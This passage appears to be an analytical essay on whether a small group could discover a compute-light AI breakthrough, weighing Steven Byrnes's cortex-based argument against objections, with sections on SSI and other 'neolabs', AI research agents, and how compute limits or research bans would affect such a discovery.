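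Others often copy an advance quickly. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. Learning that something is possible can be enough to make rivals put serious effort into it. But copying helps the leaders too, since they read the same papers and can hire the people who wrote them.

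Training on another model's output favors the followers more clearly. Ho guesses that it can cut the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Training on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output gave other models much of its reasoning ability. The smallest of these models fell far short of R1, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 percent on AIME. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output.

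In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A month earlier, Ho had described the gap as roughly constant. Such a short lag is strong evidence against the "lead" part of the insight model, because the gap should be long and growing if one company had a decisive idea that others could neither copy nor replace.

The four-month lag is weaker evidence about how ideas spread. An open model can catch up because its makers learned the leader's method, found a different one, bought more chips, or trained on the leader's output without understanding how the leader produced it. Models trained to imitate others may also do better on standard tests than in ordinary use, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

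The time between public releases also leaves out the time a developer spent working on a model before releasing it. In November 2023, reporters were already writing about the OpenAI project that became o1, ten months before anyone outside the company could use it. Measured from that date, OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek would be more than a year. A company that kept its best model for its own use could have an even longer lead that a comparison of public models would not show.

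The organizations that keep the lag short include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have large teams and thousands of chips, so a short lag does not mean that small groups are close behind. These companies are poor only compared with their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

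## Whether a small group could find the next insight

Muon and FlashAttention made an existing approach more efficient, and the companies with the most chips benefited too. A new approach could favor small groups more if it needed so little compute that extra chips hardly mattered. In June 2025 Steven Byrnes published the fullest recent argument that such an approach exists. He expects a small group to find it and soon afterward reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

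### The argument from the cortex

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and people depend on it for vision, language and reasoning. It contains about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts with random connections and learns from experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do, and simulations based on those theories have no practical use. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out.

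Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes infers that the algorithm is fairly simple from the small size of the human genome and the short time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes can accept Hanson's point that adults have learned nearly everything they know, because he claims that one compact algorithm can learn it all without engineers preparing data for each task. For example, a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice.

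Byrnes's next premise is that the algorithm needs little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI of human ability, with a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained around then, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Byrnes's figure is about 2 × 10^22, a sixteenth of what GPT-3 took. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40 percent of their peak speed, ten H100s would need about two months to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but his guess is too rough for the difference to matter.

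Others think the brain does more computation than this. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that it does roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a human lifetime, 15 times Byrnes's figure, but also that a training run of that size cost only about $200,000 in 2025. Another commenter pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. A connection in the brain may not correspond to a weight in a network, so this is weak evidence about compute, but it makes the estimate of a single graphics card look optimistic.

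The most disputed premise is that little work separates the first impressive version from superintelligence. Byrnes estimates the work at 30 person-years or less, and says that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts it at millions. He argues that language models became useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, its designers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He therefore expects the step from there to superintelligence to take two years at most, and possibly a single training run. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, his doesn't require the AI to redesign itself.

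Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely appear long after people could have built them. But he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, and says Judea Pearl's simple account of causality ended decades of confusion. Yudkowsky also used Pearl's work as his example of a real insight. These cases show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but they don't show that people have overlooked one in AI.

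His case also depends on his undefended claim that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. If he is wrong, they may get there before anyone understands the cortex. The new approach could be decades away even if he is right, and he guesses five to 25 years.

### Whether the algorithm needs an upbringing

One commenter objected that a human brain is useless without 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults. The commenter knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but none who had grown up without human contact. A correct simulation of the cortex might therefore do nothing interesting until someone raised it properly.

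Byrnes had written that simulations based on a correct theory would do everything the cortex does. In response, he changed this to say that people could turn the theory into simulations that do everything the cortex does. But he didn't think the upbringing would be hard to provide. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from created one among themselves, and curious people with a library teach themselves mathematics or engineering. He suggested giving the AI simple simulated worlds where it could move blocks around, and free access to the internet.

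The internet already exists, so this reply answers the claim that a small group couldn't afford the training. It gives less support to the idea that the algorithm is all that matters. The Nicaraguan children invented a language but not physics, and a library contains centuries of other people's work. If Byrnes's AI learned from the internet, it would depend on the accumulated content that Hanson stressed, even if three people had found the algorithm.

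### Whether one discovery would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed objection. He thinks someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet developers needed years to turn that core into today's systems. He expects that weak versions of any new approach would come first and that researchers would combine them with language models, so the new approach would partly continue existing trends instead of breaking them.

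Byrnes had challenged his critics to name a problem that would slow things down, taking years to fix while still letting the system do impressive things in the meantime. Greenblatt's candidate is inefficiency. He thinks the first systems to match top experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. Using the commenter's estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a lifetime, that is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times what Meta used for the largest Llama 3. Only a very rich company could train such a system. Reaching the brain's level would then take three years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for language models, or nearly seven if the compute needed halved every eight months.

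In July 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that these rates don't carry over. He says language models have had a long series of improvements because they depend on huge amounts of data and compute, and that a brain-like system would not. He also thinks researchers who understood the cortex in outline could quickly fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. Neither claim is easy to test before someone has a working system.

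A third participant argued that because evolution keeps a change only if it helps right away, the brain's algorithm was probably built from many parts that were each useful alone. There might be 20 such parts, and each could be hard to discover. The participant admitted that one of the 20 might still provide most of the value. Another reader answered that engineers may find the parts in a different order. For example, someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece, even though the engine evolved from cruder ones that all ran.

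Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about Go. Byrnes uses it as an example of slow progress up to human level and quick progress afterward. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human player to far beyond the best takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. A group that had reached the lower level with ten H100s would then need hundreds or thousands. A small group working in a basement would struggle to get that many, but a company could get them fairly easily, and neither would need new ideas. Greenblatt adds that programs took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go, and that imitating human players helped them do so.

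Part of Byrnes's claim is true almost by definition, because he counts time only from when the new approach first does something impressive that language models can't. As language models improve, a rival approach has to be closer to finished before it meets that standard. Outsiders might then see a sudden jump after a decade of obscure work. But the argument works only if nobody can usefully add a half-finished version to a language model. Byrnes thinks the cortex's algorithm is the one essential part and that developers already use the brain's other tricks. Greenblatt expects developers to find a way to add the unfinished version. The history of the transformer supports him, since the transformer combined attention with residual connections and other parts from unrelated designs.

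Some readers doubted that the cortex holds an undiscovered algorithm. One thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models lack counterparts to the older parts of the brain beneath it. On this view, general AI would be a language model with additions. Another noted that several architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that the real limit is scale. A third replied that these architectures might all share a flaw of the whole approach, which would also fit the evidence.

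### Who would build it first

If weak versions come first and need a lot of compute, large companies will probably build the first powerful version. Greenblatt expects someone with a big cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The data centers built for language models would still be available.

Byrnes's own account of the research makes it unlikely that whoever finds the next insight would have a long lead. He thinks it will come from people who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. Large companies read such papers, which is how they came to adopt the transformer and Muon, but he expects them to overlook this work because it will seem irrelevant until very late. That is possible, since few people took backpropagation seriously in the 1970s. But he thinks that once the algorithm worked,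 tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. The discoverers would then have to keep the algorithm secret to stay far ahead, or win within weeks.

### Laboratories that are betting on new ideas

Some investors now fund companies based on a weaker version of this belief. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, relaying a July 2026 report by The Information, describes a wave of "neolabs", companies pursuing approaches they think OpenAI and Anthropic have missed. One of the best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He says its research concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works. That sounds close to Byrnes's program, but SSI has published too little for outsiders to tell whether it is.

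Sutskever explained his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*). He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which everyone followed the same recipe. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers."

Sutskever thinks the basic problem is that models generalize far worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, because our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. It can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so well, which are recent inventions. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning. He said he had opinions about what it was but couldn't discuss them freely. Like Byrnes, he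 treats people as proof that such a method exists, though he acknowledged that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume.

Sutskever also argued that testing an idea doesn't require the largest computers. AlexNet needed two GPUs, and he said that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, equal to perhaps two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became important only after people tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI would recognize the next transformer among 50 ideas. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others, though he accepted that building the best possible system takes much more.

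At the time, SSI had raised $3 billion. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever answered that larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and divide their research among many projects. This reduces SSI's funding disadvantage but probably doesn't eliminate it.

SSI is small by headcount. It had about 20 employees in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than 1,000, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking cage before entering the office. In 2011, Yudkowsky had imagined a similar group of a few very good researchers who keep their main ideas to themselves.

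In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI expected the deal to multiply its compute tenfold within 12 months. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia, and its staff at more than 50. These figures are approximate, since SSI had already raised $3 billion and adding Nvidia's share would give $8 billion, but they imply over $100 million in funding per employee. By Branwen's estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, $7 billion would have paid for 1,400 such training runs.

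In Nvidia's announcement, Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." He would have little need for such a deal if he believed a gaming card was enough. SSI is betting that a few people can find the idea and that a large computer will then make it valuable. That fits the history of the transformer better than Yudkowsky's basement scenario does. Nvidia said it had seen some of the secret research before investing, but it also sells the chips, so its confidence is only modest evidence that the research is good. Globes reported in August that an investor expected a first model within days, but its description of a model that keeps learning as it reads relied on unnamed experts and speculation.

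Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded in 2025 after leaving OpenAI, plans to use even more hardware. NVIDIA says the company will install at least one gigawatt of its systems, which would draw as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The company may be small beside Google, but its planned hardware is far too large for a basement. It is also less clearly betting on a missing insight, because the announcement describes training frontier models and helping customers adapt them.

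Sutskever doesn't expect a discovery to give anyone a permanent monopoly. Like Ho, he thinks rivals who see that a new kind of AI is possible will try to work out how to build one, and he expects them to produce something similar after a while. Patel argued that the first AI able to learn any job could learn all of them before a competitor appeared. Sutskever called the argument valid but said his intuition was strongly against it. He estimates that an AI that learns as well as a person is five to 20 years away, which is close to Byrnes's range.

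### AI agents as extra researchers

A company of 50 people may soon be able to direct the work of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are few, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests agents could replace programmers before they replace people who judge which ideas are sound.

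Agents also don't remove the need for experiments. If Barnett's trend holds, a thousand agents that each developed one typical innovation of 2028 would together need about 10^27 FLOP for their experiments, roughly 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Running the agents takes compute too, so richer companies can run more of them.

Sutskever expects diminishing returns from copies of the same researcher, because a team benefits from people who think differently. He says language models resemble one another because companies train them on much the same data. A thousand agents based on one model might therefore propose many versions of the same idea. Agents would help a small group most if Byrnes is right that experiments will need few resources, because most of the work would then be thinking and programming. But Byrnes expects language models to be useful research tools, like search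 engines, and not to make the discovery.

### What limits on compute would do

Governments that want to slow AI could limit the compute anyone may use for training. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such a limit would also slow progress in algorithms, because the largest gains they measured grow with compute. Their fitted curves imply that if a developer had 100 times less compute for training transformers, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would shrink about sixfold. An LSTM would then need about 600 times less compute to match the developer's transformer than it needed before the cut. The sixfold figure is uncertain because the curves come from very small networks.

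A compute limit would also make it harder to find ideas whose benefits appear only in large models, since nobody could run the tests that reveal them. It would do less to hinder ideas that researchers can develop on a few chips, as they did with about half of the innovations in Barnett's list. The limit would therefore slow the improvement of language models considerably but not stop it.

If Byrnes is right, limits on large training runs would not prevent superintelligence. Governments could know the location of every large data center and still miss a group with ten H100s. A limit might even push people toward the approach that needs less compute. One commenter expected a limit to bring general AI sooner, because companies that couldn't build larger models would have to find new ideas. This is plausible if money for scaling has drawn researchers away from unusual ideas, as Sutskever says.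 But the same companies pay for much of the field's research, and a strict limit would reduce their income.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns to pause AI focus so much on language models that researchers working on alternatives could present themselves as allies. A PauseAI volunteer replied that the group opposes more capable AI of any kind.

Governments would have to restrict research itself to stop a discovery that needs little computing power. A draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Byrnes's ten H100s would fall below the monitoring threshold, so the agreement would depend on its research ban to stop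 a discovery like the one he describes.

Such a ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but to find forbidden research they would have to watch what scientists read, write and discuss. Byrnes thinks governments are too unlikely to regulate people who publish papers about toy models for the possibility to be worth discussing. He points to American export restrictions on an algorithm, which failed to stop its spread and were, he says, found unconstitutional by courts. A ban might still slow the work by cutting off funding, jobs and open publication, especially if the discovery needs many contributors, but it would be least effective against three people who already had the decisive idea.

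Byrnes therefore puts more hope in preparation. He wants researchers to work out how to give a brain-like AI safe goals, and how to test it in isolation, while the approach still looks unimportant. If he is right about the final stage, they would have at most two years once the approach began to look important.
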